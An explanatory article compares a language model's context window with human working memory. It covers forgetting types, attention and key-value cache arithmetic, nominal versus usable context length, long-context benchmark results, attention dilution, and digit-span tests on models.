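# The context window of a language model compared with human working memory: capacity, recency and overwriting

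## Human working memory, the transformer's window and the comparison between them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It bases each prediction on a limited stretch of text called its context window, which includes the user's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has pasted in, and the model's own output. Engineers measure the window in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of one. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested models with windows ranging from 8,000 to 2 million tokens.

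Working memory is the human ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind and use them in a task. Someone adding up a bill in their head, for example, must remember the subtotal while reading the next price. People who build and study language models often call the context window the model's working memory. The comparison is handy, but it combines several claims that could each be true or false. Judging them requires knowing what psychologists mean by working memory and forgetting, and how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, uses the text in its window.

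### How much people hold in mind, and how they lose it

Psychologists have distinguished a small, temporary memory store from a large, lasting one since at least 1890, when William James did so. The small store, usually called short-term memory, keeps information for about 15 to 20 seconds, or for as long as a person keeps rehearsing it, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch shifted the emphasis from keeping information to working on it. Their model has a phonological loop that holds sounds, a visuo-spatial sketchpad that holds images, and a central executive that directs what happens to the contents of both. Definitions still vary, but according to *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language*, most researchers take working memory to include both the short-term store and the processes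 that manipulate its contents. For example, repeating a phone number needs only the store, while saying it backwards also needs those processes.

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, gave the famous estimate that working memory holds about seven items. He put little weight on the number itself, and suspected that all the sevens in psychology were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". He was more interested in how people get around the limit by recoding items into larger units, called chunks, so that they can hold more information.

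In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2000) defines a chunk as a group of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use at the time. Someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters fbicbsibmirs has four chunks to remember instead of twelve. Because such grouping makes chunks hard to count, Cowan trusted only experiments that kept people from forming new ones, for example by showing a large array too briefly for rehearsal, or by making people repeat one word aloud while the items were presented. Under these conditions, people remember about four chunks on average, with a range of three to five. On this account, people reach Miller's seven when they are free to rehearse and group items. Cowan also lists seven opposing views, including that the real limit is one of time and that no separate short-term store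 exists.

Human working memory is measured in chunks, while a language model's advertised window size is measured in tokens, and this difference matters when comparing them. How much a chunk contains depends on what the person already knows, so a good chess player or an accountant will pack more into one than a beginner. Tokens come from a list that engineers fix before training starts.

Researchers agree much less on why people lose items held in working memory. One camp says that memory traces fade with time unless people refresh them. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* places Baddeley in this camp, along with Barrouillet's theory of working memory. The other camp attributes the loss to the events that occur during that time. The two explanations are hard to separate because a longer delay nearly always contains more events.

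*The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory* reports an attempt to hold the delay constant. People kept a list in mind while they did a colour task in which words and colours either matched or clashed. After 12 seconds, recall in the clashing condition was 61% of recall in a slow-paced matching condition. Since the delay was the same, time alone cannot fully explain the loss. A decay theorist can still answer that the harder task left less opportunity to refresh the list, so the list faded faster. The experimenters replied that even the slow-paced version seemed to allow no conscious rehearsal, though they granted that this was a subjective impression.

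The review *Visual memory* goes further and holds that decay does not appear to happen. It cites an experiment by Jenkins and Dallenbach in which students who slept after learning stopped forgetting once they had fallen asleep, while students who stayed awake went on forgetting. The delays ran to hours, so the experiment tells us little about a store that lasts for seconds. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* points out that researchers who believe in decay also accept interference, and that the dispute is over whether decay exists in addition. Cowan calls the question nearly intractable, because what looks like decay might equally be old items dropping out of a small store as new ones come in.

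### Four ways to lose a blood-pressure reading

Researchers can inspect the contents of a language model's context window directly, but not those of a person's working memory. Terms that psychologists sometimes use loosely are therefore worth using strictly when describing a model.

Suppose a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure three times in a day, and the upper figure is 150 at eight in the morning, 135 at noon and 120 at four. In the evening a doctor asks for the morning reading, and the nurse can't give it. There are four different reasons this could have happened.

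| Kind of forgetting | Definition | What became of the 150 | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Loss that grows with time or distance alone | It faded, and would have faded even with no later readings | Asking sooner |
| Displacement | Loss because a full store pushes old content out to admit new | There was room for two readings, and the 120 pushed it out | A bigger store |
| Overwriting | Loss because new content goes where the old was kept | There was one place for "this patient's pressure", and the 135 went into it | A separate place for each reading |
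| Interference | Failure to retrieve or use an item because similar items compete with it, though it is still stored | Nothing; it is still there, but the 135 and the 120 come to mind instead | A sharper cue, or fewer similar readings |

Displacement and overwriting are easy to confuse because in both a new item removes an old one. When the store is full, any new item, such as a phone number, can displace the 150. A new item can overwrite the 150 only if it belongs in the same place, but this can happen even when the rest of the store is empty.

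More importantly, interference leaves the item in memory, so a better question, such as one asking for "the one before breakfast", may bring it back. No question can recover a reading that has decayed or that a later one has displaced or overwritten.

Psychologists do not always distinguish overwriting from interference. *Retrieval and Encoding Interference* describes a model by Oberauer and Kliegl in which two items in working memory that share a feature compete for it, and one of them may lose it. The paper calls this feature overwriting and classes it as a kind of interference. That is reasonable for human memory, where damage to a memory and competition from other memories during recall produce much the same mistakes. In a machine, the two can be distinguished by checking whether the old content is still there.

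Interference also has a direction. In proactive interference, an older item disturbs the recall of a newer one, as when the doctor asks for the current pressure and the nurse answers 150. In retroactive interference, a newer item disturbs the recall of an older one, as when the doctor asks for the first reading and the nurse answers 120. Chattaraj and Raj introduce their tests of language models with nearly the same example, a patient whose pressure changes over a 12-hour emergency visit. They write that in retroactive interference new information tends to "displace older memories". This common usage conflates two rows of the table, only one of which can be right for a transformer.

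### What a transformer does with its window

A transformer converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) describes this vector as the model's working representation of that position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next.

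Most computation in a transformer layer happens at each position separately. Attention is the only step that brings in information from other positions in the text. Stanford lecture slides illustrate the need for it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the street because it was too tired". The vector for "it" has almost no meaning on its own, so attention has to add information from "chicken".

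Attention works as follows. From the residual stream at each position the layer computes three shorter vectors, using matrices that training has set: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what would be useful at the current position, the key for what a position has to offer to a search, and the value for the content it passes on. Write q for the query at the current position t, kⱼ and vⱼ for the key and value at position j, and d for the number of entries in a key. Then each position j from 1 to t gets a score:

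sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

The dot product q · kⱼ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. An operation called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₜ))

The output is the weighted average of the values:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and the layer adds the heads' combined output to the residual stream.

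As a worked example, suppose the window holds the three readings from the nurse's chart and a note that the patient took aspirin at two o'clock, each treated as a single token. Each key has four components, which stand for "is a pressure reading", "early in the day", "late in the day" and "is a medicine". The text ends with "the current pressure is", and the query there is (1, 0, 2, 0), which gives a weight of 1 to being a pressure reading and 2 to being late in the day. Since d = 4, each dot product is divided by √d = 2.

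| Entry | Key | q · k | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00, pressure 150 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| 12:00, pressure 135 | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| 14:00, aspirin | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 16:00, pressure 120 | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 |

So the output is mostly the content of the four o'clock entry, with a fair amount of the noon entry and a little of everything else. If the text instead ends with "the first pressure was" and the query becomes (1, 2, 0, 0), the scores for 150 and 120 change places, and the morning reading gets the 0.64 weight. The keys and values are unchanged, so the 150 was available for the first query too, but with little weight.

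The numbers are invented, and the keys in a real model are longer and rarely so easy to label, but two features of the example carry over. Softmax never gives an entry in view a weight of exactly zero, so some content from the wrong readings is always mixed in with the right one, which can cause interference. The formula also has no term for age, so any preference for recent text must come from the queries and keys, or from whatever the designers add to mark each token's position.

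The sums above stop at the current position, t, because of the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Programs usually enforce the mask by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The mask is needed because the model is trained to predict the next word of a text that is already complete. Without it, the output at the first word would have access to the second word, which it is supposed to predict. A student in an MIT lecture by Ramakrishnan (2024) called this "kind of like cheating", and the lecturer agreed.

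The mask matters for the comparison with memory because it stops tokens from drawing on later ones, so later text cannot alter the vectors at earlier positions. In the Stanford sentence, "tired" settles whether "it" is the chicken or the street, but the vector at "it" cannot include that information because "tired" comes three words later. Likewise, the key for the chart's eight o'clock reading can carry "early in the day", because the time stands next to the number. No key can carry "latest" or "out of date", since that depends on later entries. The 135 does not overwrite the 150, so the model has to sort current values from superseded ones when it uses them.

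The mask also saves a great deal of computation because keys and values that will never change need to be computed only once. The program stores them for every layer in the key-value cache. Each new token uses the keys and values of earlier tokens and adds its own to the end of the cache, leaving the existing entries unchanged.

The cache of keys and values grows by a fixed amount with each token. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel put the figure for Meta's Llama 3 70B at 320 kilobytes per token. The model has 80 layers with 8 sets of keys and values in each, and every key and value is a vector of 128 numbers stored at 2 bytes each, which makes 327,680 bytes. At that rate, 100,000 tokens of text take up about 33 gigabytes. Patel compared this with the storage in the model's weights, which, spread over the 15 trillion tokens of training text, comes to about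 0.07 bits per token, some 35 million times less. The ratio compares storage space, not useful information, and much of the cache is probably redundant, but it shows how differently a model stores its context and what it has learned.

The model retains nothing after a call ends, because its weights have not changed. When someone sends a second message in a chat, the application sends the entire conversation again, or the provider reloads a saved cache, which contains nothing that the model could not recompute from the same text. The 150 is available in the evening only if somebody puts the morning's chart, or the cache made from it, back into the context window. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has compared language models to a colleague with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. In his post, which Latent Space reproduces, the context window is all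 the short-term memory such a colleague has.

### Where the comparison comes from and what it claims

Karpathy did a lot to spread the idea, though he first compared the window with computer memory. A slide in *Intro to LLMs* (Karpathy, 2023) draws the language model as the centre of a new kind of computer, with files on a disk, a browser and other programs around it. The context window takes the place of RAM, the fast memory that holds whatever a computer is working on. Willison (2023), in *YouTube*, linked to the recorded version on 23 November 2023 and picked out this idea. In his later interview with Patel, Karpathy made the comparison with people. He said that what a model absorbed in training is a "hazy recollection", like a book someone read a year ago, whereas the contents of the window are directly accessible, more like a working memory. In support, he observed that a model gives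 much better answers about a book when the relevant chapter is in its window.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, find that most studies use "working memory" loosely, to mean a model's capacity to process information within a fixed context window. Some researchers have also given models tests from psychology. Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, used the n-back task, in which the participant says whether each item in a stream matches the one n places earlier. They concluded that ChatGPT's capacity limit was strikingly similar to the human one. The n-back task is a standard test, but Cowan excluded it from his own estimates, arguing that keeping the list of recent items up to date uses capacity that would otherwise go to storage.

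Karpathy uses "working memory" to mean a place, the window or the cache, along with its contents, while Gong and his co-authors use it to mean an "emergent ability to selectively maintain and manipulate information". A model might have an enormous window or cache and very little of this ability. A good part of the disagreement over the comparison comes from people who have one meaning in mind while arguing about the other. Rival comparisons are with a computer's virtual memory, as in the course *LLMs as Operating Systems*, or with episodic memory, the human memory for particular events.

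Taken seriously, the comparison with working memory makes four claims.

1. The window has a limited capacity. In tokens this is true by construction. It is a separate matter how much of the advertised size a model can use, and whether it has any limit that resembles four chunks.

2. Recent content counts most. Nothing in the attention formula requires this, so only experiments can establish whether trained models behave this way, and on which tasks.

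3. Older content is lost or overwritten. For text that is still inside the window of a standard transformer, the mechanism rules this out as a description of storage. The keys and values for the 150 are the same after a thousand further entries as they were after one. If the model then gives the wrong reading, the table above leaves only interference, or else some other failure to use what is there. Things change once the window is full, once someone deletes entries from the cache to save space, or in models that replace the growing cache with a memory of fixed size.

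4. What the window holds is what the model thinks with. This is the claim closest to what Baddeley and Hitch had in mind, and Huang and colleagues deny it. A person who has silently picked a number between one and ten can say whether it is greater than five, because the number is somewhere in mind, even though nobody else can see it. When a chatbot announces that it has thought of a number, the announcement goes into the window. The number does not, and the open question is whether the model is holding one anywhere else.

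## How much the window holds and how much of it is usable

Developers advertise a context window by its nominal capacity, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including both input and output. Its usable capacity is the largest amount of context with which the model still performs a given task to a given standard, so it varies with the task and the standard. For example, a model may find a phone number in a million tokens of text yet fail to add up three figures from a text of ten thousand tokens.

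### What sets the nominal size

The attention formula has no maximum input length. The same matrices produce a query, a key and a value for the ten-millionth token as for the first, and softmax can run over any number of positions. The limits come from training, from how the model encodes position, and from the computation and memory that long inputs require.

Training adjusts the weights only for the text lengths it includes. If no training text ran past 8,000 tokens, training has not tuned the queries and keys to pick one entry out of 100,000. Long training texts are scarce and take a lot of computation to process, so developers commonly do most of the training on shorter stretches of text and add a phase on longer ones near the end.

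The position code, which marks each token's place in the text, makes this worse. Many models, including Meta's Llama series, use a rotary code. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, some pairs quickly and others slowly. The rotation affects the dot product only through the difference between the two angles, which depends on how far apart the tokens are. Suppose one pair turns by a hundredth of a degree per token. In training on 8,000 tokens, the difference never exceeds 80 degrees. At a distance of 18,000 tokens it reaches 180 degrees, which flips the sign, so a match that used to raise the score now lowers it. Developers can slow the rotation to bring longer distances back into the range of angles covered in training, and then train the model a little more at the new length.

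Computation is the next limit. Each attention head compares every token's query with the key of that token and of each earlier one, which takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens. That is about half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many.

Some designs avoid the quadratic growth with sparse attention, in which each token attends only to a selection of earlier positions. According to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), the company's method selects positions by their content, and the computation for both selection and attention grows in proportion to length. The method needs 23 times less computation per attention layer than ordinary attention at 128,000 tokens and 575 times less at 4 million. The model produces its first token after 10.28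 seconds for a million tokens of input and after 45 seconds for 4 million, a little over four times as long for four times the text. In any sparse-attention design, the selection step may miss a token the answer depends on.

The last limit is memory for the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 70B has the same layout as the Llama 3 model in Patel's example, so the first five factors again multiply to 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kB for each token. Its full window of 128K tokens, which is 131,072, therefore needs 42.9 billion bytes, exactly 40 GiB. That is about half the memory of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes. The model's weights are larger, at about 140 gigabytes, but all users can share one copy of them, while each conversation needs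 a cache of its own.

Designers can shrink the cache by having query heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 query heads in each layer, and each group of eight shares one set. If every query head had its own set, the cache for a full window would be 320 GiB. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve the cache's size, with some loss of precision.

Very long windows are hardly practical without savings of this kind. *100M Token Context Windows*, a post by the AI company Magic, estimates that a cache for 100 million tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in that series, would fill the memory of 638 H100s for a single user. That is roughly 51 terabytes, or 510 kB per token.

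### Window sizes in late 2026

Context windows of about a million tokens are now common among the most capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of that size for the model and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens. OpenAI publishes test results for GPT-6 Astra on inputs of up to a million tokens. Prices have partly followed the costs described above. Willison's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (2026) noted with surprise that in March 2026 Anthropic charged its standard rate across the whole million tokens for those two models, while OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000 tokens and Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000.

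Smaller companies advertise larger windows. Subquadratic introduced SubQ Savant, with 4 million tokens, on 2 December 2026. The startup Mirendil (2026) advertises 10 million tokens for its model Fern and considers that enough for days of an AI agent's work. *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the October launch, puts this at roughly 23 megabytes of code, or nearly half a million lines. Outsiders could not yet check how much of the window is usable. Mirendil had done a basic validation on a standard benchmark and promised full long-context results later, and in mid-November EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) still listed access to Fern as "coming soon".

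Magic has announced a window larger than 10 million tokens. Its post presents a design for 100 million and reports test results on chains of one to six links between hashes, which are random-looking strings. Recall was perfect up to 32 million tokens, 95% at 50 million and between 85% and 95% at 100 million. Magic had trained the model on hashes, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would handle a novel or a legal archive of that length.

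Each developer uses its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Roberts warns in *Needle Threading* that equal token counts from different tokenizers often represent substantially different amounts of text. Fern's figures average 2.3 bytes of code per token. A tokenizer that averaged 3.5 bytes per token on the same code would need only 6.6 million tokens for it.

### Finding an item and working something out

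The oldest common test of usable capacity is the needle in a haystack, in which the tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model to find it. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) explains that a model that supports long inputs may not use them well, and notes that some earlier long-context models failed even this test. Roberts also tested 17 leading models and found that many could follow several threads of information through a text at once with little loss, but that for many the effective limit was well short of the supported length.

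A good score on the needle test is weak evidence of how much of the window a model can use, because the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence. Chroma, a database company, makes this criticism and built variants in which the question and the hidden sentence match only in meaning. The NoLiMa benchmark also keeps shared words to a minimum. nrehiew explains in *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* that the model therefore needs at least one step of reasoning to connect the two. For example, the hidden sentence might be that a woman lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be who has been to Paris.

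Removing irrelevant text before the model answers can greatly improve accuracy. *UNREAL* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports an accuracy of 1.0% on the NoLiMa benchmark at 128,000 tokens. When the same model's internal representations were used to select the relevant passages and the rest of the text was removed, accuracy rose to 24.83%. The model's weights were unchanged, so the surrounding text accounts for a good part of the failure. About three-quarters of the answers were still wrong, perhaps because the selection had dropped the needed sentence or because the model could not make the connection even in a short text. On another benchmark, LV-Eval, at 256,000 tokens, the gain was much smaller, from 49.97% to 54.66%.

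Newer models do far better on harder versions of the search. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the answer to one of them, say the third. GraphWalks fills the window with a list of one-way links between points. In its breadth-first task, the model must find the points that lie a given number of steps from a starting point. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and from Agentpedia, which quotes Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanied the Claude models.

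| Model | Test | Score at the shorter length | Score at the longer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |

All four models lose accuracy as the input grows, but GPT-6 Astra loses very little on MRCR. If the standard is 90% on this test, GPT-5.6 Sol's usable capacity ends at around half a million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra's extends to the top of the tested range. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so a user who chooses a quick answer may get lower accuracy.

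An easier GraphWalks task asks only for the points with a direct link to a named point. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on it at a million tokens, compared with 79.4 for the breadth-first search at the same length. Both tasks use the same kind of list. The easier one requires finding every entry that mentions a particular point, while the breadth-first search uses the results of one search to start the next, so an early omission affects later steps. Comparing these tasks gives better evidence than comparing unrelated tests that a model can be good at finding information but worse at reasoning with it. Savant, for example, scores 92.6% at 4 million tokens on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that includes retrieval, tracing, aggregation and question answering, and 68% on LongBench v2, a test of understanding with inputs from 8,000 to 2 million tokens. RULER and LongBench v2 differ in many ways, so the gap could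 have several causes.

### Long inputs when the model can recite what it needs

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that models do worse on long inputs than on short ones even when they can find the relevant passage, so difficulty finding it is not the only harm long inputs do.

The experimenters divided short problems into evidence, which held the facts, and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, where models find it easily, and the question at the end, with irrelevant essays by the programmer Paul Graham in between. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and a simple exercise in which the model was given the values of 50 variables and had to add up three of them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and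 the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with a nominal window of 128,000 tokens, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. At about 7,000 tokens, its accuracy on the variable sums had already dropped by 59% from a baseline of 96%, while perfect recitals had dropped by only 8%.

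The content of the essays might have interfered with the tasks, so Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell on every task, by 7% to 48% at 30,000 spaces, for both Llama and a second open model, Mistral 7B. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and the model has to find x3, which is x2 plus 46. Given the short prompt, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the repeated question, it correctly works out that x2 is 100, but three lines later it writes that it does not have the value of x2 and gives no final answer. The value was in both the prompt and the model's own output, so this can't be a failure of storage.

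Next they masked the filler, so that the models attended only to the evidence and the question, as in the short prompt. The only remaining difference was the greater distance between their encoded positions. The table gives each model's accuracy with no gap, and the change in percentage points with 30,000 masked tokens between the evidence and the question.

| Task | Llama, no gap | Change | Mistral, no gap | Change |
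|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Since no filler was visible to the model, distance must be responsible for this result. Du and colleagues connect it with earlier work that attributes such effects to a bias in training, where some distances occur much more often than others. This explanation fits what we would expect from the rotary code, but the experiment does not test it directly.

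In another version, the spaces came before the evidence, so the evidence stood right next to the question, but accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Both models use a rotary code, which represents only how far apart tokens are, so moving the evidence and question together to a later position should make no difference. However, the long prompt also added thousands of tokens for attention to cover. Together, these two experiments suggest that the gap between relevant tokens and the presence of irrelevant ones are separate causes of the harm, although the paper's title attributes it to length alone.

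It is unclear how far this applies to today's best models. The two open models are small, and 30,000 tokens nearly fills Mistral's window of 32,000. Larger commercial models of the time did much better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every variable sum right at all lengths, and with 30,000 spaces GPT-4o lost 7 points in school mathematics while Gemini gained 6.2. The paper's results for Claude are identical for two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored. Du and colleagues did not measure recital in the commercial models, so the finding that performance drops despite perfect retrieval comes only from Llama and Mistral.

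The experiments suggest a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant passage and then receives a new, short prompt containing only that passage and the question. On school mathematics with essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy at 26,250 tokens from 35.5% to 66.7%. For GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, the gains were at most 4 points. The method depends on the model finding the right passage, which was easy by design in the first experiment but often isn't in real documents.

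### How much information attention passes on

Models fail at some tasks even when the input is fairly short. Deciding whether more than half of the 200 blood-pressure readings on a chart are above 140 is a different kind of problem from finding the 37th reading, because the model has to combine information about every reading at the last position, where it produces its answer. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) propose that models can carry only a small amount of information accurately from one position to another, and they call this amount the effective bandwidth.

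An imaginary solver makes the idea precise. Its input is split in two at any point. The solver sees all of the second part, but from the first it gets only a summary of *a* bits, written without access to the second part, and *b* individual tokens, each chosen by checking it against the second part. The restriction on the summary mimics the causal mask. A problem counts as easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, and hard if *a* or *b* must grow with the input.

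Finding the 37th reading is easy because it requires only one well-chosen token (*a* = 0, *b* = 1). The majority question is hard because a few readings can't settle it. The summary must contain a running count, and a count up to *n* needs about log₂ *n* bits. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a summary that grows more slowly than this is too small, even when the solver can also look at a number of tokens that grows almost as fast as the input. Another hard problem is deciding whether a chain of one-way links connects two points, which is closely related to the breadth-first task in GraphWalks.

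The experimental results matched the theory fairly well. Schnabel and colleagues gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models 100 instances of each problem at each length and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. Most models did well on the easy problems at every length. On the hard problems with 200 items, none did better than guessing. The pattern held in more realistic material, where models were much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at saying whether most reviews were positive.

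The models' failure to take a majority vote over 200 items is odd, because the summary needs only 8 bits and the vectors inside a large model contain thousands of numbers. The architecture can carry that much, so the limit must come from how the models learned to use it in training. Schnabel and colleagues accept this but say they do not know the root cause. They suggest that low bandwidth might even help a model generalise in ordinary language, where exact counts seldom matter.

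A large window can make up for narrow bandwidth if the model uses some of the space to write out intermediate steps. Schnabel and colleagues prove that if the solver can add its own notes to the input and read them back, 2 bits and 3 tokens per step are enough for any problem a computer can decide, although the number of steps may be impractically large. In the tests, about 250 words of reasoning helped only modestly, mostly on the smaller problems. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could write as much as they needed, did very well on the hard problems, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens.

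The arrangement of a text matters as well as its length. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five small open models the same statements twice, first in an orderly sequence and then with statements from different problems shuffled together. Average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1% on mathematical word problems and from 97.9% to 83.7% on chains of facts, although the amount of text was the same. A token count can't predict this loss, just as a letter count can't predict how much of "fbicbsibmirs" a person will remember, because that depends on whether they recognize FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

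### How a large window can dilute attention

The softmax formula suggests a simple reason why more text should do harm. Suppose that one token in the window holds the answer, and that its score is higher by Δ than the score of each of K other tokens, which all have the same score s. The weight on the answer is then

exp(s + Δ) / (exp(s + Δ) + K exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + K e^−Δ)

The s cancels, so only the lead Δ and the number of competitors matter. With a lead of 10, each competitor gets about 22,000 times less weight than the answer, which sounds like plenty. But the competitors' weights add up:

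| Other tokens (K) | Weight on the answer when Δ = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.002 |

The answer's score and stored value are the same in every row. Of the four kinds of forgetting, its loss of weight is closest to interference, except that the competitors need not resemble the answer if there are enough of them. From outside, the loss can look like displacement from a full store, because the answer becomes harder to use as more text arrives. Unlike displacement, it can be reversed by removing the filler.

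If a token's attention score can exceed the others by no more than a fixed amount, its weight must approach zero as the text gets longer. Schnabel and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn of a similar result, that an individual token's influence on attention tends to zero as length increases.

Real models may not fail for this reason. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of K to keep the same weight on the answer, which is about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. Going from a thousand competitors to a million therefore raises the required lead from 10 to 16.9. Training on long texts may produce such leads, and designers can help by multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with length. Sparse attention reduces K by leaving most tokens out of the sum. The assumption of equal scores is also artificial, because most tokens in a real text may score far below the few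 plausible candidates.

A small weight also doesn't necessarily prevent the model from using the answer. In the row for a million tokens, the answer contributes 0.02 of its value vector, and the filler contributes 0.98 of an average over a million others. If those million vectors point in unrelated directions, they nearly cancel out, and the answer's contribution is still about twenty times as large as the filler's. If they share a direction, the filler's contribution is much larger than the answer's. Even when the filler nearly cancels out, the attention head's output is small compared with what the residual stream already contains, and later layers may or may not pick it up.

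Dilution is one of several plausible causes of the results on long inputs. It could explain Ginsburg's gain from removing text, but so could interference from passages that resemble the right one. It could also explain why blank spaces hurt Llama and Mistral even when the evidence was right beside the question. It can't explain the losses with masked filler, because K was no larger there than in the short prompt. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on inputs of up to a million tokens, so dilution is not a fixed barrier at that length. A direct test would measure the weight on the needed token as filler accumulates, artificially restore it to its short-prompt value, and check whether the model answers correctly again.

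## Keeping several items apart: memory-span and n-back tests

Language models can repeat lists of digits many times longer than a person can manage. But on the n-back task, which involves comparing each item with the one n places earlier, many models have scored about as badly as people and made similar mistakes. The size of the context window can't explain the difference between these results, because neither test comes close to filling the window and the earlier items stay in it during both.

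### Repeating digits forwards and backwards

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine language models. In the digit-span test, participants saw digits one at a time, then typed them in order. Each length had two lists, and the score was the longest length at which the participant got both right. People averaged 6.88 digits, close to Miller's seven. All nine models, from the small Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were perfect up to 20 digits.

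A person has to remember the digits after they vanish from the screen, whereas a model still has them in its window and only needs to copy them. It can do this by searching the original list for the digits it has just written and then writing the one that follows.

Some tests require more than copying. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) asked six open models from 2024 to repeat lists of 50 digits and reverse lists of 15. They also used two tests that interrupt the memorising with other work. In operation span, the participant checks a sum before each item to remember. In reading span, the participant judges whether a sentence makes sense before each word to remember. The table gives average accuracy over thirty versions of each prompt, with rough human figures that de Langis and colleagues estimated from published studies.

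| | 50 digits forwards | 15 digits backwards | Operation span | Reading span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 21% | 93% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 59% | 92% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 18% | 99% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 83% | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 0% | 96% | 66% |
| Qwen2 72B | 100% | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| People (approximate) | 0% | 0% | 53% | 48% |

The models beat people on nearly all of these tests, since a typical person can reverse only about five digits. When a model copies 50 digits perfectly but fails to reverse 15, the digits fit in its context window and are equally available in both directions, so the reversal itself must cause the failure. Newer models have mostly overcome this problem, at least for lists of this length. In tests by Wang and colleagues, people averaged 5.90 digits backwards and Llama 3 8B averaged 9.08, while the other eight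 models all averaged more than 19.

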